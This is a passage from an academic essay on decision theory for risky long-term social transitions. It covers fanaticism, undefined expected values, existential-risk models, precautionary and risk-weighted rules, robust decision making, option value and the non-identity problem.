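If a one-in-a-thousand chance can outweigh everything else, so can a one-in-a-trillion chance, provided the prize is large enough. Fanaticism is the view that no chance above zero is too small for this. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it exactly. For any certain good of value v and any probability ε above zero, there is some finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for sure.

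Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities. Donating $2,000 to the first will certainly save one person from malaria. The second researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the malaria charity could save a billion people. The same is true if the number of future lives is finite but large enough.

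Rejecting fanaticism is difficult. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. The person dies that night after making 50,000 trades, which left less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

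Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles must be one of three kinds. On a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, the final ticket is better than the first. On a timid theory, some trade along the way is not an improvement, however much the prize grows and however slightly the chance falls. On the third kind of theory, one gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

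Timidity seems less sensible when applied to particular cases. Suppose a raffle ticket gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and, on a timid theory, no larger prize could make up for cutting that chance to 9.9%. Beckstead and Thomas make the same cut in 1,000 steps. After the first step, a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people otherwise. After the second, it saves 100,000 people 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. Each step looks like a clear improvement, because it nearly always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. After the last step, a winning ticket saves nobody 1% of the time, so the chance of saving anyone is 9.9%, and the prize is enormous. Anyone who accepts every step has accepted the trade that the timid theory rejects.

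Capping value is one way to be timid. If no future could count for more than 200,000 units, the one-in-a-thousand branch would add only 91 units to path B, and B would still fall short by 709 units. But a cap makes the value of an action depend on how much good there is elsewhere. If good things that happened long ago in distant galaxies had already brought the total close to the cap, relieving the poverty of hundreds of millions of people would have almost no value. Wilkinson raises the same problem about events in ancient Egypt.

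Another way is to ignore outcomes below some probability. But anyone can divide an outcome into more detailed versions. Ordinary success on path B could happen in millions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and the rule would then ignore success. Beckstead and Thomas describe a rule that avoids this by ignoring the best and worst ends of the distribution except to break ties. But with a threshold of 1%, this rule would ignore a 0.9% chance that the transition kills everyone.

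Most people who reject fanaticism do so because it seems absurd. Wilkinson answers that human intuition handles small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons to distrust a first reaction to a tiny probability, but they don't show which way to correct it. A theory that implies all charity should go to positronium research still has a large burden of proof.

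Fanaticism also applies to disasters. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it to include the claim that, for every bad outcome, there is a disaster so much worse that even a tiny chance of it is worse than that outcome. An opponent of path B could therefore outweigh any ordinary benefit by naming a terrible enough future, just as a supporter could name a wonderful enough one.

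### Futures that have no expected value

Some gambles have no expected value at all, even though every possible outcome is finite. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, counted as a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. The probability of n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the outcomes contribute

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms in that order approaches about 0.69. Taking two losses after every gain instead makes the sum approach about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

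Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that humanity's real prospects may have the same problem as the game. He imagines life spreading through space in separate clusters. As the universe expands, the clusters move too far apart to affect one another, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Each cluster may die out or found another, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. If the two are equally likely, life certainly ends at some point, but the average amount of life before then is infinite.

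Very large futures don't become unlikely fast enough to keep the expected value finite. In the simplified distribution that Wilkinson uses, each doubling of size makes it only about 29% less likely that humanity's future exceeds that size. Each successive doubling therefore adds about 41% more to the expected value than the one before, and the sum grows without limit. The average life might also be bad, in which case the same calculation gives a sum that falls without limit. The expected value has to combine both sums, so it is undefined.

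If path A and path B both lead to such futures, neither has an expected value and the rule can't rank them. It can't even rate two options as equally good when the choice between them makes no known difference to the future, such as which breakfast cereal to eat. If there is any chance that the model is right, the combined prospect has no expected value either, even though growth may be physically impossible beyond some point and some disasters might strike every cluster at once.

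A decision rule that gives less weight to extreme outcomes would restore an answer, but it would no longer be neutral about risk. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value. One extension orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares outcomes at the same position. If path B lowers every possible total by 800 units and changes nothing else, this method correctly rates it 800 units worse. But it gives no answer when a transition changes humanity's chance of survival.

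His preferred method also cuts an equal share off the best and worst ends of the distribution before averaging the difference, then lets that share shrink towards zero. It can compare options that affect survival, but adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options can change which one it ranks as better. It also brings back something like fanaticism, because if the distant future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people today.

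If a comparison covers 1,000 years and there is an upper limit on what each year can be worth, expected values always exist. They may not exist for a future with no known limit, so people who appeal to such a future to justify a harmful transition can't simply treat its expected value as a very large number.

### Why the most promising plan disappoints

Choosing the option with the highest estimate also favours overestimated options. Suppose a government knows that a modest reform would be worth 200 units more than path A. It also considers three radical plans, each actually worth 200 units less than path A. Its estimate for each radical plan is wrong by 1,000 units, with an equal chance of being too high or too low.

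The estimates are right on average, but seven times out of eight at least one radical plan gets the high estimate of 800 units. The government then chooses it over the modest reform and loses 200 units. Including the times it chooses the reform, the government averages 150 units below path A, when always choosing the reform would have put it 200 above. With ten radical plans instead of three, it would almost never choose the reform.

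The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the usual result of similar plans, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model. The error comes from the estimates rather than the rule, because an expected value that already includes this correction doesn't have it.

However, the correction needs a record of similar plans, and the most ambitious transitions have few precedents. It also has to account for choices that nobody reports. An advocate who tries ten models of one transition and publishes only the most favourable has probably chosen an overestimate, even though they considered only one plan.

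### Whose gains, by whose values?

If path B succeeds, it is worth 9,000 units more than path A over 1,000 years but 500 units less over the first 50, which is roughly how long most people who live through the dip have left to live. Someone who can't decide whether future people count might give each view equal weight and average the two figures. The average is a gain of 4,250 units, which is not the value of path B under either view.

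Averaging across moral views also gives the most influence to whichever view involves the largest numbers. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who deal with uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility must be reckless if they think there is any chance that a reckless theory is correct.

A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In *How to neglect the long term* (2023), Wilkinson compares two futures, illustrated here with small numbers. In the first, ten people alive today have excellent lives worth 100 units each, and 90 later people have acceptable lives worth 60. In the second, the same ten people have lives worth 60, and 110 later people, all different from the 90 in the first future, have lives worth 100.

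| | Ten present people | Later people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people do best | 1,000 | 5,400 | 6,400 |
| Later people do best | 600 | 11,000 | 11,600 |

The second future has higher total and average welfare, spread slightly more evenly. But it is worse for all ten present people, and it isn't better for anyone, because the later people would otherwise never have existed. Wilkinson argues that anyone who denies that the second future is better must think something matters besides the total, the average and equality, and people with a person-affecting view can accept that.

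An analyst can show much of what a single expected value hides by reporting gains and losses for each group, and a separate expected value for each view about who counts. Readers then have to weigh several answers, but they can see what they disagree about.

### How continuing danger shrinks the future

Very large expected values usually depend on humanity having a very long future. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how strongly this depends on risk in later centuries. If each century is worth v and carries a constant risk r of extinction, the expected value of the future is

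V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later risks. The cut is worth f × v, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is higher, the cut prevents more extinctions but there is less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the running example, a century on path A is worth 10,000 units, so cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 1,000 units, only 200 more than the 800 lost in the dip.

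In Thorstad's model, higher existential risk doesn't make reducing it more urgent, and if later centuries become more valuable, it makes the same proportional cut worth less. Many people who care about existential risk think it is high and expect that to make reducing it more urgent. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20%.

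The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of the paper, calculates the value, in present centuries, of the same cut if the risk is 20% per century for a limited time and then falls.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
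| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The cut is worth anywhere from about 1,000 to 1.6 million of the example's units, while the dip stays at 800. The paper compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for one weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and is better off enjoying the time left.

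Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but natural risks are a tiny part of the total in most estimates, and a hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars too. He also doubts that growing wealth will make people safer. One of his objections, that the danger comes from technology rather than consumption, applies only to an early version of that argument. But he expects countries to leave the cost of safety to one another, and he notes that some protective technologies are themselves dangerous, such as equipment for deflecting asteroids, which could also direct one at Earth.

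The 2022 version calls the idea of a short dangerous period "probably false", while *High risk, low reward* concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. The difference matters because even a small chance that the idea is right has a large effect. If someone is 99% sure that the danger is permanent, but gives a 1% chance to it lasting two centuries and then falling to 0.1%, the cut is worth about 0.26 centuries. More than half of that comes from the 1% chance, just as most of path B's expected value comes from an unlikely, extraordinary future.

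How long the protection lasts also matters. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extends the model so that risk and value can change from year to year. In one case, the yearly extinction risk is 0.2229% for a century, about 20% in total, and then 0.01% until the universe ends in year 10,000. If each year is worth the same, halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 29 years of life at today's level, and halving it for the whole century is worth about 600. A transition that makes the world safer only until the next government takes office should therefore get a small fraction of the credit given to one whose protection lasts.

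### Does the possibility of ruin end the calculation?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong method when an action might cause irreversible harm on a global scale. Such harm lasts forever, so they treat it as infinite, which means even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They conclude that nobody should take such an action without near-certainty that it is safe, and that the people proposing it must supply the proof.

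Small risks add up. A one-in-10,000 risk may look reasonable on its own, but so will the next one. A government that approves ten transitions, each with a 3% chance of ruin, has accepted a total chance of about 26%.

The argument is weaker when doing nothing can also lead to ruin. Suppose doing nothing (path A) carries a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, while switching to path B carries a one-off risk of 3% and then 0.01% a year. Over 200 years, the chance of extinction is about 18% on A and 5% on B. If extinction is infinitely bad, both paths have an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value can't rank them. A rule that forbids any action with a risk of ruin would prevent the switch to B and keep society on A, the more dangerous path.

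Taleb and colleagues regard some background risks as practically zero because life on Earth has survived natural variation for billions of years. That is a fair reason to treat nature as a safe baseline when deciding whether to release a new organism. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a society that already has nuclear weapons, because its baseline includes dangers that have existed for only a few decades.

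The infinite loss is also doubtful. If path A has a constant 0.1% risk each year, its expected future is about 1,000 years long, so extinction today would mean a finite loss of about 100,000 units. If the future really could last forever, the value of a permanent improvement would also be infinite by the same reasoning. Taleb and colleagues assume that gains must be finite, but a method that adds up harms over all time must do the same for benefits.

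One can keep their concern without the infinity by choosing the path with the lowest total chance of ruin and comparing ordinary gains only when paths tie. In the example, this rule favours B. But following it would mean accepting any amount of hardship for the slightest reduction in that risk. Their warning that evidence of ruin always arrives too late to use is easier to accept.

### What expected value still does well

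Expected value is most reliable when the options have the same distant future. Suppose a government can carry out path B in two ways with the same chance of success, but one protects the poorest people and so halves the loss in the dip. That version is 400 units better whether the transition succeeds or fails, and we can know this without estimating the value of the next million years.

A single expected value works well for choices that governments make many times, such as which roads to repair or which vaccines to buy, because the results average out and governments can check their estimates against past cases.

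Even for a transition without precedent, the calculation can show what someone would have to believe to support it. If the example's other numbers are right, a person who thinks path B has a 70% chance of success over 1,000 years only has to show that the chance is above 54%.

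## How can the options be compared without one number?

Path B can be better than path A and still not be the best choice, because a government can often carry out the same reform more gradually. On path C, the society gets 90 units a year for 40 years, and then 105 a year if the reform succeeds or 98 if it fails. Assume that B and C succeed or fail together, for instance because both depend on whether other countries open their markets. Over 1,000 years, the totals are:

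| | Reform succeeds | Reform fails |
|---|---|---|
| Path A | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Path B | 109,000 | 89,400 |
| Path C | 104,400 | 97,680 |

Path C has the highest expected value if the chance of success is between about 35% and 64%. Path A is best below that range, and B is best above it. Forecasting research gives little reason to trust an estimate as precise as 50%, which would favor C. If a government can say only that the chance is between 30% and 70%, each of the three paths is best in part of that range.

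### Dominance, worst cases and regret

One option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. A version of path C that took 60 years to reach the same later levels would be worse than C whether or not the reform succeeded, so the government could reject it without estimating any probability. But none of the three paths dominates another, because B is best if the reform succeeds, A is best if it fails, and C is second in both cases.

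Stochastic dominance applies more widely because it compares the chances of reaching each level of value. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose two versions of path B are both certain to reach at least 89,400 units. The first reaches 109,000 if harvests are good, which has a 60% chance, and the second reaches 109,000 if there is a trade agreement, which has a 65% chance. The second does worse if harvests are good and there is no agreement, but it still stochastically dominates the first because it has a higher chance of reaching 109,000. Anyone who prefers more value to less can accept this reasoning, however much they dislike risk.

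But stochastic dominance rarely settles a hard choice. A is certain to reach 100,000 units, C is certain to reach 97,680, and only B can reach 109,000, so none of the three dominates another unless success or failure is certain.

Choosing the option with the higher total can also go against what everyone affected wants. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) describes two policies whose results depend on a coin toss. Under the first, Ann gains 12 units on heads and loses 8 on tails, while Bob gets nothing. Under the second, Bob faces that gamble and Ann gets 1 unit for certain. The second policy's total is one unit higher however the coin lands. But both people prefer the first policy, Ann because the gamble is worth 2 units to her on average, and Bob because he dislikes risk. Everyone affected may likewise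 oppose a reform that shifts risk onto people who can't easily bear it, even if its total is higher in every scenario.

A very cautious government might choose the option with the best worst case, a rule known as maximin. In the table, that is path A, even if the chance of failure were one in a million or success on path B were worth a billion units. The choice also depends on which scenarios analysts include. Suppose they add one in which the reform fails, but the old order would have collapsed anyway in year 200, leaving 70 units a year. Path A is then worth only 76,000 units, and C has the best worst case.

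Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a scenario and what the best option would have yielded there.

| | Regret if reform succeeds | Regret if reform fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Path B | 0 | 10,600 | 10,600 |
| Path C | 4,600 | 2,320 | 4,600 |

Someone who wants the smallest possible maximum regret chooses C. Unlike maximin, this rule gives some weight to opportunities that the government might miss. But the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds path D, a violent revolution worth 120,000 units if it succeeds and 70,000 if it fails. Its largest regret is 30,000, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But D has the best outcome if it succeeds, so adding it raises every other path's regret in that scenario by 11,000. The largest regret is now 20,000 for A, 15,600 for C and 11,000 for B, so the choice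 changes to B. An advocate of harsh reform could therefore get it chosen by proposing a harsher option that everyone will reject.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. The second has the higher expected value, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

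The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to allow for such preferences. For an option with two possible outcomes, its value is

worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome),

where p is the chance of the best outcome. The function r represents a person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of doing better counts for only 25%. With more than two outcomes, one starts from the worst and adds each improvement in turn, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

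At a 70% chance of success, path B has the highest expected value, 103,120 units against 102,384 for C. Squaring the probability reduces the weight on success from 70% to 49%. C is then the best option at about 101,000, followed by A at 100,000 and B at about 99,000. A person with this attitude to risk should choose A if the chance of success is below about 59%, C if it is between 59% and 80%, and B if it is above 80%.

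Buchak's theory lets people give extra weight to the worst outcome, so it can explain a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both sides, so someone who maximises expected utility can't have both preferences, however they value the money.

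Because r always rises with p, a person using the theory never chooses a stochastically dominated option. But no one can determine the right r from the evidence. At even odds, squaring p gives the worse outcome three times the weight of the better one, and Buchak suggests that five times is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Within that limit, two governments with the same forecasts and values can choose different paths.

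### Can caution favour extinction?

In the example, disliking risk makes path B less attractive because B has the worst possible outcome. When the worst outcomes can happen only if humanity survives, disliking risk can also make survival less attractive. Pettigrew develops this into an argument against longtermists who judge a future by its total happiness.

His model includes a very long happy future worth 10¹⁹ units, with a probability of one in 100,000, and an equally long miserable one worth −10¹⁹, with a probability of one in ten million. Extinction within a century has a 1% chance, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to a middling future. By expected value, the happy future counts a hundred times as much as the miserable one, so making survival more likely is a great improvement. If r(p) = p^1.5, which is milder than squaring, the weight on the happy future falls to about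 3 in 100 million and the weight on the miserable one rises to about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future then counts about five times as much as the happy one, and raising the chance of extinction looks better than doing nothing.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this. He says he does not know what to conclude, and he expects many readers to reject either the longtermists' account of value or their view that only outcomes matter. The result holds in his model whatever the current risk of extinction. But at this mild level of risk aversion, it reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future a few times more valuable, or if efforts to prevent extinction also make the futures in which people survive sufficiently better.

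Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that someone worried about a miserable future should work on its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism and war. Moving a given amount of probability from misery to a good future is better than moving it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that any realistic attempt to cause extinction would probably involve violence and could make a long miserable future more likely. This is a strong practical reply, but it doesn't show that the theory would give the right answer if the only choice were between earlier and later extinction.

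Pettigrew extends the argument to people who don't mind risk themselves. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide whether to continue through a dangerous section without consulting the others. Three would want to turn back and five would want to continue. He thinks she should turn back, and concludes that when a choice might harm others, the more cautious among them should get extra weight. Since most people dislike risk, even a bold decision-maker might then have to act cautiously. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the case better. This duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

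It is also unclear how to defer to people whose existence depends on the choice. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe someone who could have a child during a turbulent period or a different child later, in a stable one. The earlier child would have a risky life and grow up cautious, so by that child's attitude the parent should have waited. The later child would have a safe life but grow up bold, and by that child's attitude the parent should not have waited. Either decision is therefore wrong if the parent defers to whichever child exists.

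Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means looking at each person's own prospects, not applying their caution to everyone's total welfare. But someone who isn't born in some outcomes has no level of welfare there, so their risk-weighted prospects are undefined. Twenty years of upheaval on path B would change who is born, so respect for attitudes to risk offers little help with the long-run comparison, though it could guide how the government treats people already alive.

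### When the chance of success is a range

If the government knows only that the chance of success is between 30% and 70%, it might allow any option that is best at some point in that range, in which case all three paths pass. If it allows only options that are best throughout the range, none of the paths pass.

A more decisive rule is to choose the path whose lowest expected value in the range is highest. All three paths have their lowest value at 30%, where A is worth 100,000 units, C 99,696 and B 95,280, so A is best. But if the range started at 35%, C would be best. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that such rules give too much weight to the most extreme probabilities. Here, the choice between A and C depends on whether the lower limit is 30% or 35%, which the government is unlikely to know.

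The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in 1966 that people with no idea of the probabilities should choose the option that is best over the largest share of the possible probabilities. If the only options are A, no reform, and B, the harshest reform, A wins because it is best at every chance of success from 0 to 54%. Adding C, a moderate, gradual path, changes the choice to B, because A is then best over 35% of the range, C over 30% and B over 36%.

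Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which similar candidates split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. They think the problem is worse for policy choices than for elections, because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

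### Looking for a good enough result

In approval voting, people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar candidates don't take votes from each other. The corresponding decision rule is robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. It suits deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the values.

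The table gives the share of the range from 30% to 70% in which each path's expected value is good enough by each of four standards.

| Good enough means at least | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,500 units | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| 100,000 units | 100% | 40% | 89% |
| 101,000 units | 0 | 27% | 51% |
| 103,000 units | 0 | 2% | 0 |

A new option can't change these figures, so adding path D would not affect the ranking of the other three. But small changes in the standard can change which path ranks first. A government that demands 103,000 units has to choose B, even though B is likely to fall short. One that demands only 99,500 needs another way to choose between A and C.

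Mogensen and Thorstad think the standard should be fixed in advance for this reason. Analysts who work on deep uncertainty usually define a good enough result as one with low regret, which makes the standard depend on the list of options again. A result can also have low regret and still be a disaster. If a runaway greenhouse effect made Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, regret would be low because no other choice would have avoided the catastrophe.

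A deeper objection is that measuring shares of a range may bring in the precise probabilities the rule was supposed to avoid. If every chance of success from 30% to 70% counts equally, the average is 50%, and one could simply calculate expected values at that figure. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that the evidence may support only the range as a whole. No single figure within it would then be correct, so a share of the range would not be the probability of being right. They are unsure how convincing this reply is, and it fails when analysts count scenarios, because exactly one scenario will happen.

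### Robust decision making

All the rules above start from a finished table. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out robust decision making, a method for building and testing the table. Analysts use computers to explore many possible futures without first deciding which is most likely.

Analysts begin by sorting what they know into four parts, which they label with letters.

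| Part | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertain factors that the decision-makers can't control | Whether the reform succeeds, how long the society lasts |
| L | Levers, the actions available now | Paths A, B and C |
| R | Relationships that link actions and uncertain factors to results | The yearly value of each path after success or failure |
| M | Measures of how good a result is | Total value, or the value for a particular group |

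A computer then combines the uncertain factors in hundreds to millions of ways and calculates how each action would turn out. Traditional scenario planning usually relies on three or four written stories, and Lempert and colleagues consider any list that short arbitrary. They also note that people are drawn to stories about a single dramatic event, which makes slow changes easy to miss.

Next, the analysts look for a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. They then use a computer to search for futures in which it does badly. In the example, C has the smallest maximum regret over 1,000 years, but a search would find other assumptions under which it does not. If the comparison covers less than 165 years, A has the smallest maximum regret, because the gains from reform have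 less time to build up. A also has the smallest maximum regret if a failed path C leaves the society below about 91 units a year instead of at 98. The government can then investigate how long a period the comparison should cover and how badly off a failed path C would leave the society, rather than the exact chance of success.

Finally, the analysts use these weaknesses to design better strategies, then repeat the analysis. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood walls. A first round of analysis might suggest a layout that nobody had considered, or show which differences between future floods matter most for the choice.

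Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application, published in 2000, in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert examined whether governments should use a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, or both. Robalino and Lempert simulated an economy of many different energy users whose decisions affected one another. There were too many combinations of assumptions to test them all, so a search program selected 1,611 plausible futures to represent them. The two researchers then identified the five factors that mattered most and compared the policies by regret as those factors varied.

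Robalino and Lempert found that combining a tax with subsidies can work better than a tax alone if energy users have different preferences and either the technology offers large savings as its use grows or people learn about it by adopting it. They also mapped the results against two probabilities, that climate damage would be high and that the economy would depart from standard assumptions about learning and economies of scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. A government could therefore choose the combined policy without agreeing on exact figures, as long as it agreed that neither probability was low.

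Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, and found that no fixed strategy was robust. They therefore looked for strategies that respond to new information. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) describe a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost of the cuts. A government on path C could similarly set a limit on hardship in advance and slow the reform if hardship reached it.

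The method still requires judgement. Somebody has to choose the model and the limits of each uncertain factor, and if the model leaves out civil war, no run will include one. Lempert and colleagues also don't specify how small a regret has to be for a strategy to count as robust. It is too early to know whether governments that use the method get better long-run results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that existing evaluations look at how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them. For now, the case for the method depends on its reasoning, which is most convincing when the search finds a better option or a hidden weakness.

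### Keeping options open

An irreversible choice prevents people from using what they learn later, a drawback that the original table omits. Option value is the benefit of still being able to choose after learning more. Suppose the society stayed on path A during a ten-year study that would show whether the reform would succeed. If the study showed that it would, the society would switch to B and get 108,900 units in total, only 100 fewer than if it had started at once. Otherwise, it would stay on A and get 100,000.

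If the chance of success is 60%, waiting has an expected value of 105,340 units, compared with 101,712 for C, the best immediate choice. The option to wait is therefore worth about 3,600 units. Waiting would be slightly better even if the opportunity for reform had a two-in-three chance of disappearing during the study.

If the government can answer the question only by trying the reform, it could follow path C for ten years and then either switch to B or return to A. If those ten years answered the question and returning to A caused no further loss, the totals would be 108,800 units after success and 99,900 after failure. The largest regret would be 200 units, compared with 4,600 for a government that had to stay on C whatever it learned.

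People who cannot estimate how much they will learn can still compare how much freedom each first step leaves them. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 1972 proposal by Jonathan Rosenhead and his colleagues to measure a first decision's robustness by the share of acceptable long-run plans it leaves possible. If a cautious start leaves eight of ten acceptable plans available and a revolution leaves two, their scores are 80% and 20%. But the count treats every acceptable plan as equally valuable and equally likely to be needed. As with shares of a range, splitting one plan into several could change the result.

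Option value can also conflict with risk-weighted expected utility. In a deliberately unrealistic example, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets whose civilisations have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 units each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. Squaring the probabilities makes each planet's gamble worth −2, so an empty planet, worth 0, is better. Humanity can end its own civilisation now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of working and would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet too.

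Ending humanity now has a risk-weighted value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5, even though someone who thinks neither gamble is worth taking should want the power to stop both. Waiting has the lower value because it adds a middle outcome in which both planets are empty, which reduces the weight on the utopia from 49% to 12% but the weight on the dystopia only from 51% to 28%. A government that applied the same risk-weighting rule to a harmful reform could, in some cases, reject a delay that would give it more control over the result.

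## May the harm be imposed on the people who suffer it?

Even if path B succeeds, it doesn't break even until the end of year 100, so almost nobody alive at the start lives long enough to gain from it. Suppose each person's life follows the society's average. A baby born on the first day who lives to 80 spends 20 years at 40 units below path A and 60 years at 10 units above it, and ends up with 200 units less than on path A. Among people who live to 80, only those born after the fourth year of the dip gain overall.

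A government that starts path B is therefore making some people worse off so that others can live better. According to many moral theories, such an act could have the better result and still be wrong. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* describes two kinds of limit. Side-constraints forbid treating people in certain ways, such as killing them, even when more good would come of it, so they limit what the government may do to people on path B. Prerogatives let people give their own lives and families more weight than an impartial observer would, which limits what the government may expect them to give up.

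### People who would not otherwise exist

Most of the gains on path B go to people who would never have been born on path A. This raises the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Mogensen illustrates it with Hiroko, a woman who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, but if she waits a year, her child will be born sighted. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare, and invites readers who disagree to substitute something else.

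Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. But waiting wouldn't help the blind child, because a child conceived a year later would be somebody else. The blind child has a life worth living and could not have had any other. If Hiroko goes ahead, she seems to do something wrong, yet she makes nobody worse off than they would have been.

An upheaval changes who is born across a whole population. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out in *The Paralysis Argument* that a delay of a few milliseconds can affect which of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. Within a few years, nearly all the children on path B would be different people from those on path A.

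These people can't say that the transition made them better off, because path A would not have included them. If the reform fails and they live at 90 units a year, they can't say it made them worse off either. Only people who were alive or already conceived at the start would exist on both paths, and nearly all of them are worse off on path B. So if an act can wrong people only by making them worse off than they would have been, every complaint is against path B, however good the later state is. But few people accept what the same reasoning implies, which is that a government could be excused for burying waste certain to poison people in 200 years, provided the victims owed their existence to that policy and still had lives worth living.

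### Priority for the worse off

Theories that rank populations by how well off people are, regardless of who they are, can compare the two populations. Prioritarianism, for example, gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Suppose an extra unit of welfare counts four times as much for someone half as well off. One formula with this property adds −1/w to the total, instead of w, for each year a person spends at welfare level w.

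| | Total welfare | Priority, everyone falls to 60 | Priority, half fall to 20 and half stay at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of later gain needed to make up the dip | 80 | 147 | 440 |
| Chance of success B needs over 1,000 years | 54% | 62% | 75% |

The average fall is 40 units in every column, so a simple total is the same whether the dip is shared evenly or very unevenly. Under this version of prioritarianism, the very uneven dip is three times as bad as the even one. Giving priority to the worse off can also favour a transition. Raising one person from slavery at 10 units a year to freedom at 100 counts 13.5 times as much as one person's fall from 100 to 60, compared with 2.25 times on a simple total.

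Some prioritarians apply the extra weight to whole lives instead of single years. A man who dies at 40 during the dip then counts as one of the worst off, even if his last years were no harder than his neighbours'. Either way, prioritarians add gains and losses together, so enough later gain can outweigh any loss. The theory by itself sets no limit on what a government may do to people during the transition.

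### When a great deal is at stake

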